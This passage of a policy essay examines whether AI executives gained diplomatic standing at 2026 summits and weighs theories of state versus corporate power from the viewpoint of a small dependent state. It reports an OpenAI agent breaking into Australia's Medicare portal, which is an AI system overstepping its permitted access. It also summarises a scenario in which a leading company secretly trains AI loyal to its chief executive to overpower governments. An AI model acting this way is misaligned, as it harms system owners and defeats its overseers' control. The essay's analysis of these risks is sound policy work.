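The format had a precedent in Deauville, but the executives' position had changed. Behram observes that the G7 was now courting people it had until recently treated as subjects of regulation, and Altman arrived as the supplier of something the other governments feared losing.

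Most small states did not attend the G7 meeting. Besides the seven members and the European Union, the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto lists participants from eight countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea, Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The other 178 of the UN's 193 members had no representative of their own. The European Union could speak for 24 of them, but nobody represented the remaining 154, including San Marino. The smallest country to take part was Qatar, a major gas exporter.

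Unlike the companies, the guest countries could endorse the summit's documents or decline to. Kenya's president may have received less attention in the room than Altman, but his government's support counted as a state's. According to the G7 Research Group, South Korea, Kenya and Egypt supported the statement on economic growth, and all five guest leaders supported the one on children's safety online. Macron said at his closing press conference that the partner countries had helped the G7 agree on a text.

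### Geneva and the Security Council

Less than three weeks later, the UN brought all its members together in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue in August 2025, and two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it.

Companies took part as "stakeholders", a category they shared with universities, campaign groups and technical bodies. Digital Watch's *The age of tech exceptionalism is ending* (2026) described the plan in May as four themes, each chaired jointly by one government and one stakeholder. A company's expert could therefore be nominated to lead a discussion alongside a minister, on the same terms as a professor or campaigner. Stakeholders could also contribute their views, but the Assembly's resolution left it to the two state co-chairs to summarise the Dialogue and to governments to negotiate any common understandings.

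San Marino thus had the same standing in Geneva as the United States, and higher standing than OpenAI. But the Dialogue makes no binding decisions, and it had no role in deciding who abroad could use Mythos 5.

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had briefed the Council on AI in 2023. The Council may invite anyone it thinks can inform it, but briefers cannot vote and have no right to be invited again.

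The executives used the occasion to ask governments for rules. Altman said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted faster systems for reporting AI incidents, and that Amodei proposed narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

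The states disagreed on how to respond. In ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that the task could not be left to them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques that force other countries to take sides. Washington and Beijing both held vetoes, so the executives' pleas were unlikely to produce a resolution.

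Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, also warned against hesitation. Few reports gave him more than a sentence. But Liberia, which had once depended on Firestone for credit, held an elected seat on the Council and could vote on any measure put before it.

### A "morally binding" commitment

Six days after the Council meeting, Trump and six technology executives signed a document at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. It has four parts:

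- Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- It gives a team enough authority to stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
- It hires an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work.
- A committee of its board of directors reviews the auditors' reports.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and said he had signed it as president (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). It contains no means of enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

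President Trump and six executives signed the document, but the companies promised him nothing that a court could enforce. Although the signatures make it look like an agreement between equals, it is legally weaker than Iran's oil concession of 1933, which was a contract.

Other countries got even less from it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. None of the four steps would require a company to warn a foreign government sooner. No public authority in any country receives the auditors' reports.

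Görgen also describes talks since July in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, and one of its tasks would be to define how developers report incidents. If governments adopt its definitions, the companies will have had more influence over the rules than they have had through any summit.

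Amodei also wanted legislation. By Görgen's account, he had dinner alone with Trump two days before the signing, and the next day he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. He set out a fuller plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their labs. The government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

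Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that drafts its own regulation, and large developers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. But the power to stop a training run would also apply to Anthropic, which is among the companies most likely to attempt a dangerous one. The plan would change little for a foreign government, because the decision to block or allow a model would still be made in the United States, by officials in Washington instead of a company in San Francisco.

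### Whether executives were treated as peers

| Event | Access to leaders | Influence on the text | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deauville, 2011 | A formal session | Slight | Guests of the host |
| Danish ambassador, 2017 | Denmark sought access to companies | No text | None as diplomatic partners |
| Digital Geneva Convention, 2017 | Not the aim | Microsoft proposed a treaty that states did not negotiate | None in treaty-making |
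| Seoul, 2024 | Some executives joined the leaders' online session | Strong, over their own promises | Signatories of a voluntary text |
| Evian, 2026 | Lunch and private meetings | Possible but unproven | Guests of the host |
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | Mostly officials | Through contributions; states negotiate | Stakeholders |
| Security Council, 2026 | A public briefing | No text | Invited briefers without a vote |
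| White House commitment, 2026 | Lunch with the president | Probably strong | Signatories of an unenforceable text |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Dinner with the president | His proposal; Congress decides | That of any other lobbyist |

Axios was right about the executives' access to heads of government. In June 2026, Altman could speak privately with more of them in one day than most foreign ministers do in a year. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, calls the executives quasi-diplomatic players "almost on a level with national leaders", which is fair as a description of where they were seated.

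The claim fails on legal standing. Kenya, like OpenAI, was at Evian by invitation, because the G7 has no charter and its host chooses the guests. If the next host invites neither, Kenya will still have all the rights of a state. Altman seems to have understood this better than some of the reporters, since he told the leaders that OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States". Amodei's company was still obeying the June directive, an order that one state could not have given another.

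Influence on the text is harder to judge because nobody has published the drafts. Judging by the record, companies have had the most influence over voluntary promises about their own conduct, and much less over what states promise one another.

The 154 states without a representative had no say in the discussion about who would have access to the most capable models, even though they kept their equal standing with the states that took part.

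### The case for and against a seat

The strongest reason to invite the executives is that they know things governments need to know. Kirton writes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that the release of Mythos had shocked all of them. A developer can say which tests are feasible and what its next model will probably be able to do. Companies also have to carry out any rules governments agree on, and Kirton argues that companies need those rules to be coordinated so they don't face eight different sets.

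Jarnecki and Mott would go further and consider formal membership for large technology companies in some international organisations, perhaps with a vote on technical standards. They argue that this would subject the companies to rules as well as give them a voice. There is a precedent at the International Labour Organization, where employers' delegates have voted on labour treaties since 1919 without employers being treated as states. But those delegates represent employers in general, and workers' delegates vote beside them. The lunch at Evian had no such delegates for the people who use AI systems or lose work to them.

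Critics reply that the executives answer to no public. Voters in Kenya or San Marino cannot dismiss them, though shareholders can dismiss some. The executives also have a commercial interest. When Lehane linked common standards to continued access to models, he was describing both a diplomatic arrangement and the terms on which foreign customers would keep buying from his company. Governments can get much of the same knowledge from people without that interest. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke to the Security Council at the same meeting as Altman, and Britain's AI Security Institute had run its own tests of Mythos Preview.

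The argument that companies deserve a seat because they must comply with the rules is weaker than it sounds. It also supports a seat for a health ministry that runs on a foreign model, which will lose the service if its country fails to qualify as a trusted partner. Expertise is a good reason to hear the companies, but they can be heard in public, where other states can answer. The Security Council heard Altman and Amodei in public, and Liberia's ambassador also spoke. At Evian they made their case in private, to governments that had mostly been chosen for their wealth.

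## Competing accounts of where power lies and what should change, 2021 to 2026

The lunch at Evian fits two opposite theories of power. An executive who eats with presidents may be a ruler in his own right, or he may be there because one of them finds his company useful. Political scientists, lawyers and AI forecasters have argued over this since 2021, and the changes they recommend depend on which theory they accept. Most of them are thinking of the United States, China or the European Union. San Marino needs to ask whether each remedy would make it less dependent, because one that gives Washington firmer control over American companies may not.

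### Companies as sovereigns in digital space

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", with a handful of technology companies joining states as centres of power. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer accepts that companies have shaped policy before, but argues that the East India Company, Exxon and the German chemical maker IG Farben worked in physical space and, at least nominally, through governments. Today's technology companies built the digital space where people spend much of their lives, and they write its rules. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) adds that these companies also supply a growing share of the phones, networks, payment systems and cloud services that a modern economy runs on.

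Bremmer's main evidence came from the days after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No official had told them to. Bremmer also credits Microsoft, and not the National Security Agency, with discovering the Russian hackers who had broken into American government departments. (The security firm FireEye actually found them first, but FireEye is a company too, so his point survives.)

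The companies made a decision of great political importance by themselves, but they were using a freedom that the state had given them, because American law lets a private website turn away a user, even a president. Bremmer grants much of this. Servers, data centres and employees are all on some state's territory, and corporations exist only because legal systems create them, so he calls the companies' rise partly a policy choice.

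Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* revised the account in 2025. He still thought companies had gained power, citing Musk's refusal to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea. But governments had fought back with chip export bans and industrial policy. Companies that relied on open borders, such as Apple and Tesla, suffered, while Microsoft and Palantir profited from their closeness to the American government. Some founders who once hoped to escape the state were now trying to take it over. Musk spent nearly $300 million on Trump's return to office and then received wide authority over the federal bureaucracy. Bremmer now feared a fusion of state and company power. He described a United States where a few companies shape public policy, a China where the Communist Party controls the companies, and everyone else caught between the two.

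Musk left the government within weeks of that essay and soon fell out with Trump. His authority over the bureaucracy had come from the president, so he lost it when he left, but he kept control of SpaceX's satellites, which Ukraine's army still needed. The technopolar account is therefore more convincing about companies that own infrastructure than about founders who take over governments.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, goes further than Bremmer and denies that the state is still the primary actor in competition between great powers. As part of her evidence, she compares Nvidia's market value with Germany's GDP, which mixes a stock with a flow. A better example is Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which she also cites. The company said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target American warships, and it identified an attempt to extract civilian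 records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Detecting such operations used to be the work of intelligence services. But Newman also cites the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which is at least as good evidence of a government's power over a company.

Eurasia Group concluded in 2023 that regulating AI effectively would require giving the major technology firms a formal role in making the rules. This would bring companies and governments closer together, which is hard to reconcile with Bremmer's later warning about fusion. A dependent state such as San Marino would gain little, because it would have to persuade both its supplier and the supplier's home state, and the supplier would help decide its own obligations.

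### States that still command

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, wrote the best-known reply to Bremmer. In extracts published by Boston Global Forum as *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he observes that the number of independent states has kept growing since 1945 because national groups still want states of their own. He adds that in an emergency people turn to their government rather than the head of Apple, and that governments gave companies privileges such as limited liability. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

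Walt also asked which would still exist in a hundred years, Facebook or France. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, repeats the question and adds that a company cannot complete a merger that the authorities oppose, refuse to pay a digital tax, or sell a service that breaks local law. Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might keep its products out of the European Union because of EU rules, but withdrew the threat a few days later. Bradford concludes that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market.

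Drezner's *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* cites events from 2022. A TikTok insider said that China's government would rather destroy the company than let an American firm buy its algorithm. Washington restricted chip sales to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and he did not answer when a European commissioner told him that the platform would follow European rules. Drezner adds that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made an argument similar to technopolarity about multinational companies half a century earlier, and that decades of research then found that world politics had not been transformed.

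Some of this reply now looks weak. Drezner also took Meta's falling share price as a sign of how quickly corporate power fades, but four years later Meta planned to invest up to $145 billion in a single year. France will probably outlast Facebook, but a company can do a great deal before it closes. The East India Company, for example, took Bengal from its nawabs long before it was dissolved.

The account is stronger when it explains why a company's power can serve its home state. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two American political scientists, call the mechanism weaponised interdependence. If much of the world's business in something passes through a few hubs, the state that governs those hubs can monitor that business or shut others out. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) applies the idea to American controls on chip exports. The directive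 of June 2026 extended the mechanism to models. In his column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), Ross Douthat took the directive as a warning that Washington would hold the "on-off switch" for models that other economies relied on.

On this view, the inequality that matters is between states. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that every G7 member was party to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states were party to none.

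"States still command" is therefore true of only some states. Nearly every example in Walt, Drezner and Bradford involves a government that hosts the company or controls a very large market. If San Marino banned ChatGPT, OpenAI would have little reason to negotiate. Even powerful governments do not always use their power. Bradford says that the American industry has so far avoided binding regulation by arguing that weaker companies would help China. Bradford also says that the European Union is now loosening its own AI rules. If the reporting on Kherson is right, nobody in Washington told Musk to cut Ukraine's connection there.

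Bradford wants governments to regulate companies and to cooperate with one another, for example through treaties on autonomous weapons. Regulation by a large market can also help small countries, because developers may apply European rules to the models they sell everywhere if training a separate model for each market is too expensive. Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It could give a hospital in San Marino a safer model without San Marino passing a law, but San Marino has no vote on those rules, and they do not oblige anyone to keep supplying the country.

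### Power that runs both ways

In a reply published on the same page as Walt's argument, Alex Pentland of MIT called the choice between states and technology companies a "false dichotomy". *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) turns this kind of objection into a framework. It defines power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable the other. It then classifies actions by which of the two is acting and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. For each of the four resulting combinations, it lists political, economic and technical mechanisms and works through a case.

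| Who acts | Effect on the other side | Case | Some of the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Weakens the state | Meta's platforms in the United States and Russia | Foreign influence campaigns; recommendation algorithms |
| State | Weakens the company | The European Union's digital laws | Audits; fines of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover |
| Company | Strengthens the state | DeepSeek in China | Censorship; surveillance; national prestige |
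| State | Strengthens the company | American AI policy under Trump | Deregulation; support for the Stargate data centres |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models at a fraction of the cost, although the United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Nvidia's market value then fell by a record amount. Singh and Reuel describe several ways in which DeepSeek strengthened the Chinese state. R1 follows the government's line on Taiwan, the Uyghurs and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, as Chinese rules on generative AI require. Chinese officials presented the model as proof that their country could compete despite the American controls. Hundreds of products and government services reportedly use DeepSeek's models, including surveillance systems that report to the security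 services.

DeepSeek also fits the other three combinations. Censorship weakens the company by limiting what its models can say, while official adoption strengthens it. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so Beijing cannot easily control who uses the model. Because one company can fit all four combinations, the framework is useful for describing a relationship but cannot predict who would win a dispute.

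The framework also doesn't distinguish a company's own government from a foreign one, so it leaves out the relationship that matters most to a dependent state. In the Meta case, Russian operatives tried to weaken the United States by using an American company's platform to interfere in an American election. Stargate raises the same difficulty. American support for OpenAI strengthens both the company and the American government, so another country that buys from OpenAI faces a stronger supplier and a stronger foreign government.

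Singh and Reuel acknowledge several limits. They have no measure of how much power either side gains or loses. Their cases come from the great powers, and they suggest India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates for future study. They often cannot tell whether a company meant to weaken a state. They cover mainly 2023 to 2025 and leave out longer-term reactions, such as a government becoming dependent on the surveillance tools that first made it stronger.

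Srivastava and Bullock explain why companies can have so much power but so little status by distinguishing sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. States reserve the institution for themselves, an arrangement the political scientist Samuel Barkin calls a "sovereignty cartel", so even the richest technology company cannot join. The practice is the daily work of governing, which states often do with companies. The European Union, for instance, regulates American technology firms in the name of digital sovereignty but also works with them to build its "sovereign cloud".

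Srivastava and Bullock therefore reject a technopolar order in which companies replace states. They expect governments to seek sovereignty over AI, by controlling the infrastructure, and sovereignty through AI, by using it to govern better. The companies' home state can use them to pursue both. For a dependent state the two can conflict, because a ministry that buys the best foreign model may run its hospitals better but have less control over them. A French government commission similarly said in 2024 that weak control of the technology meant one-way dependence on other countries.

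Supporters of this third account offer many tools but no single remedy. Singh and Reuel list antitrust cases, export controls, compulsory safety tests, government data centres and the threat of cutting a company off from the electricity grid. Most of these tools work only where the company has its headquarters, its machines or a large market. San Marino cannot cut the power to a data centre in Texas, for example, though it could pass a law on where its data must be stored or hire its own engineers.

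### A company a few months ahead

The first three accounts describe the present. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, considers what might happen if AI greatly speeds up AI research. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. For example, only AI may be fast enough to find software flaws before an attacker's AI does. This is manageable as long as several companies sell AI of similar quality.

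Her conclusion depends on one company being a few months ahead around the time of "AI research parity" (roughly when AI systems contribute as much to AI research as people do) and on very fast progress after that. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. At the ordinary pace, the leader is three months' worth of progress ahead. If AI makes research ten times faster, the leader makes two and a half years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, before its rival's research speeds up too, and that lead could be decisive. If research becomes only twice as fast, the gap is six months' worth, which could be fairly harmless.

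Cotra sees two ways for the leading company to gain power over a government. It could sell its AI to the army and the police, which would have no adequate alternative. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on foreign agents. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

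A reader called Linch replied under the essay that governments were much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and to control how their models were trained and released. This view gained some support seven days after Cotra published the essay, when the Commerce Department's directive took Anthropic's newest models off the market. A government could also act through the companies that own most of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use.

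But a government can intervene in time only if it knows what a company has built. The June directive concerned models that Anthropic had already released, whereas Cotra's second route involves one that nobody outside the company can use. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, observes that the laboratories building new models hold most of the knowledge about their strengths and weaknesses. A government might also seize an AI that the company had secretly trained to obey someone else, and the AI would still do so under its new owner. The reply is persuasive if progress is slow enough for officials to follow, but much less so if the decisive change takes a few months inside one company.

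A dependent state has reason to worry even if the reply is right. If the United States took over a company years ahead of everyone else, the American government would have that lead over every other country.

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. She proposes two rules instead:

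1. A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
2. A company must train its models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls that stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise.

An outside body would have to check that companies followed either rule.

The first rule would let "anyone" buy the model, as Cotra puts it. If that includes foreigners, the rule could help dependent states more than any other remedy here. San Marino would have access to the same models as the company's own staff, if it could pay. But the United States would have to give up export controls like those it used in June. The rule would also have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to attackers as well as defenders, unless the rule made an exception for dangerous models. Someone would then again have to decide which countries could buy those models.

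The second rule raises the question of whose law the model should obey. Suppose that San Marino's pension office uses an American model and the United States sanctions one of the pensioners. The model would refuse to pay if it followed American law, but not if it followed San Marino's. American law is the natural choice for Cotra's purpose, which is to stop a chief executive from controlling the American government, but a dependent state would need models that follow the law of the place where they operate. This would have drawbacks too, because people in a dictatorship might be safer with a model that sometimes refused their government's orders. Foreign governments would also want to help check compliance, since they could hardly rely on an inspector who answered only to Washington.

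### Public power and private power

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks the most important divide may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. Machine learning began largely in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Companies' lawyers outmatch the government's, and most states outside the European Union have been wary of new laws for fear of losing business. In his summary, users have an interest in restraining the companies but no leverage over them, while the companies have the leverage but no interest in restraining themselves.

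His account explains why a voter in California and a minister in San Marino might have the same complaint. But it puts the American and Sammarinese governments on the same side, although the American government can order Anthropic to stop serving the Sammarinese one. Moving power from private to public hands helps San Marino only if San Marino gets some of that power or can use rules that bind the new holder.

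The first proposal is to break up the companies. When Chesterman wrote, American agencies were suing Google, Apple and Amazon, and had failed against Microsoft and Meta. The European Union had placed extra duties on the largest platforms instead of splitting them. He considers China the only country to have succeeded, with a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that wiped trillions of dollars off technology shares and divided Alibaba into six groups. This probably overstates the break-up, because the six groups stayed under one parent, which in November 2023 cancelled plans to separate its cloud business. China showed that it could frighten the companies, but Alibaba remains one of the country's main AI developers.

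If a real break-up produced competing suppliers, a dependent state would benefit because its ministries could switch suppliers more easily. But if all the new companies were American, Washington would have as much power over them as before.

Chesterman's precedent for nationalisation is the British law of 1858 that transferred the East India Company's powers to the Crown. He can imagine governments treating AI infrastructure as a public utility if regulation failed and the systems became essential to security, but in January 2026 he saw no appetite for it. By June, Douthat thought one possible path led to "nationalisation in all but name".

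Nationalisation would give the home state's voters some control over the technology, at least in a democracy. Other states would remain as dependent as before, but on one government instead of several companies. In some ways, they might be worse off. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for foreign customers, while a government laboratory might care more about diplomacy than sales. Segal warns that even if the US government only overstepped in its relationship with private laboratories, it would erode foreign trust in American technology.

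A dependent state's legal position would improve, however, because the acts of a government department are the acts of the state. The ban on economic coercion, which does not bind OpenAI as a private company, would apply to a department that ran ChatGPT. The improvement would be smaller if the US government only bought shares in a separately managed company, because ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. San Marino would also need a court or some other way to enforce its claim. Placing duties directly on companies would make ownership irrelevant, but those duties would still have to be enforced.

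Chesterman uses the history of atomic energy to examine international institutions. Early plans to put atomic energy under international control failed. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which would give countries nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use if they gave up seeking the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with inspectors to check that they complied.

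Chesterman doubts that this would work for AI. Nuclear energy needs particular materials that are unevenly distributed, and bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI has far more uses and is much harder to contain. Governments have shown little interest in an AI agency. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, they asked the UN Secretary-General only to propose an office to coordinate existing work. International organisations are also poorly suited to involving companies directly, and many governments oppose doing so. Eisenhower spoke eight years after Hiroshima, and Chesterman sees no comparable shock from AI. He fears that without one, governments will build the institutions too late.

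The nuclear bargain is still relevant to dependent states because it dealt with access as well as danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. An AI version might give countries access to advanced models for defending their networks if they accepted inspections of how they used the models. But such a right may not guarantee supply. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed a group that set its own conditions for sales, so a country could have a treaty right to the technology and still find nobody willing to sell it.

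### Pooling by middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together, warning that if they were not "at the table" they would be "on the menu". For AI, this could mean sharing data centres, training a common model or buying as a group. It is the only one of these remedies that dependent states can begin without permission from the United States or China, although they would still need chips.

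Newman objects that middle powers assume states are still the primary actors, when companies already have the seats at the table that Carney wants. This is a weak objection to pooling, because customers have good reason to act together when suppliers are powerful. She also argues, more practically, that these countries play only a marginal part in developing AI. Bradford likewise doubts that Europe can compete with the United States or China in large language models, and thinks it should concentrate on applying AI in industries where neither country has a built-in advantage.

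Training costs support Bradford's doubt. If ten countries split the cost of a frontier model equally, and that cost keeps multiplying by about 3.5 a year, each country's share will exceed today's full cost in less than two years. Staying a year or two behind the frontier would be much cheaper, and the resulting models would probably be good enough for paying pensions or translating documents.

Middle powers may get more from what they already control. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Japan also supplies essential equipment, so American control over the chip supply depends partly on these allies' cooperation. Together they could offer to keep cooperating if Washington promises to give notice before cutting off a model, a promise none of them could easily get alone. Douthat also thinks such expertise could preserve some of Europe's leverage. Using it this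 way is dangerous because the United States could retaliate by withholding chips, but each side would have something to lose.

San Marino is not a middle power and has no equivalent of ASML. If Canada, Germany and Japan built a shared model, San Marino would have to ask them for access instead of an American company. It would still gain an alternative supplier outside American control, as long as those countries could run the model without American services. How much more it gained would depend on the terms of membership. If small countries could join for a fee based on their size, with a guaranteed share of the computing capacity and a vote on any decision to cut off a member, they would have a say over their supplier, which none of the other remedies gives them. But the larger members would pay most of the bill and might not agree to equal votes.
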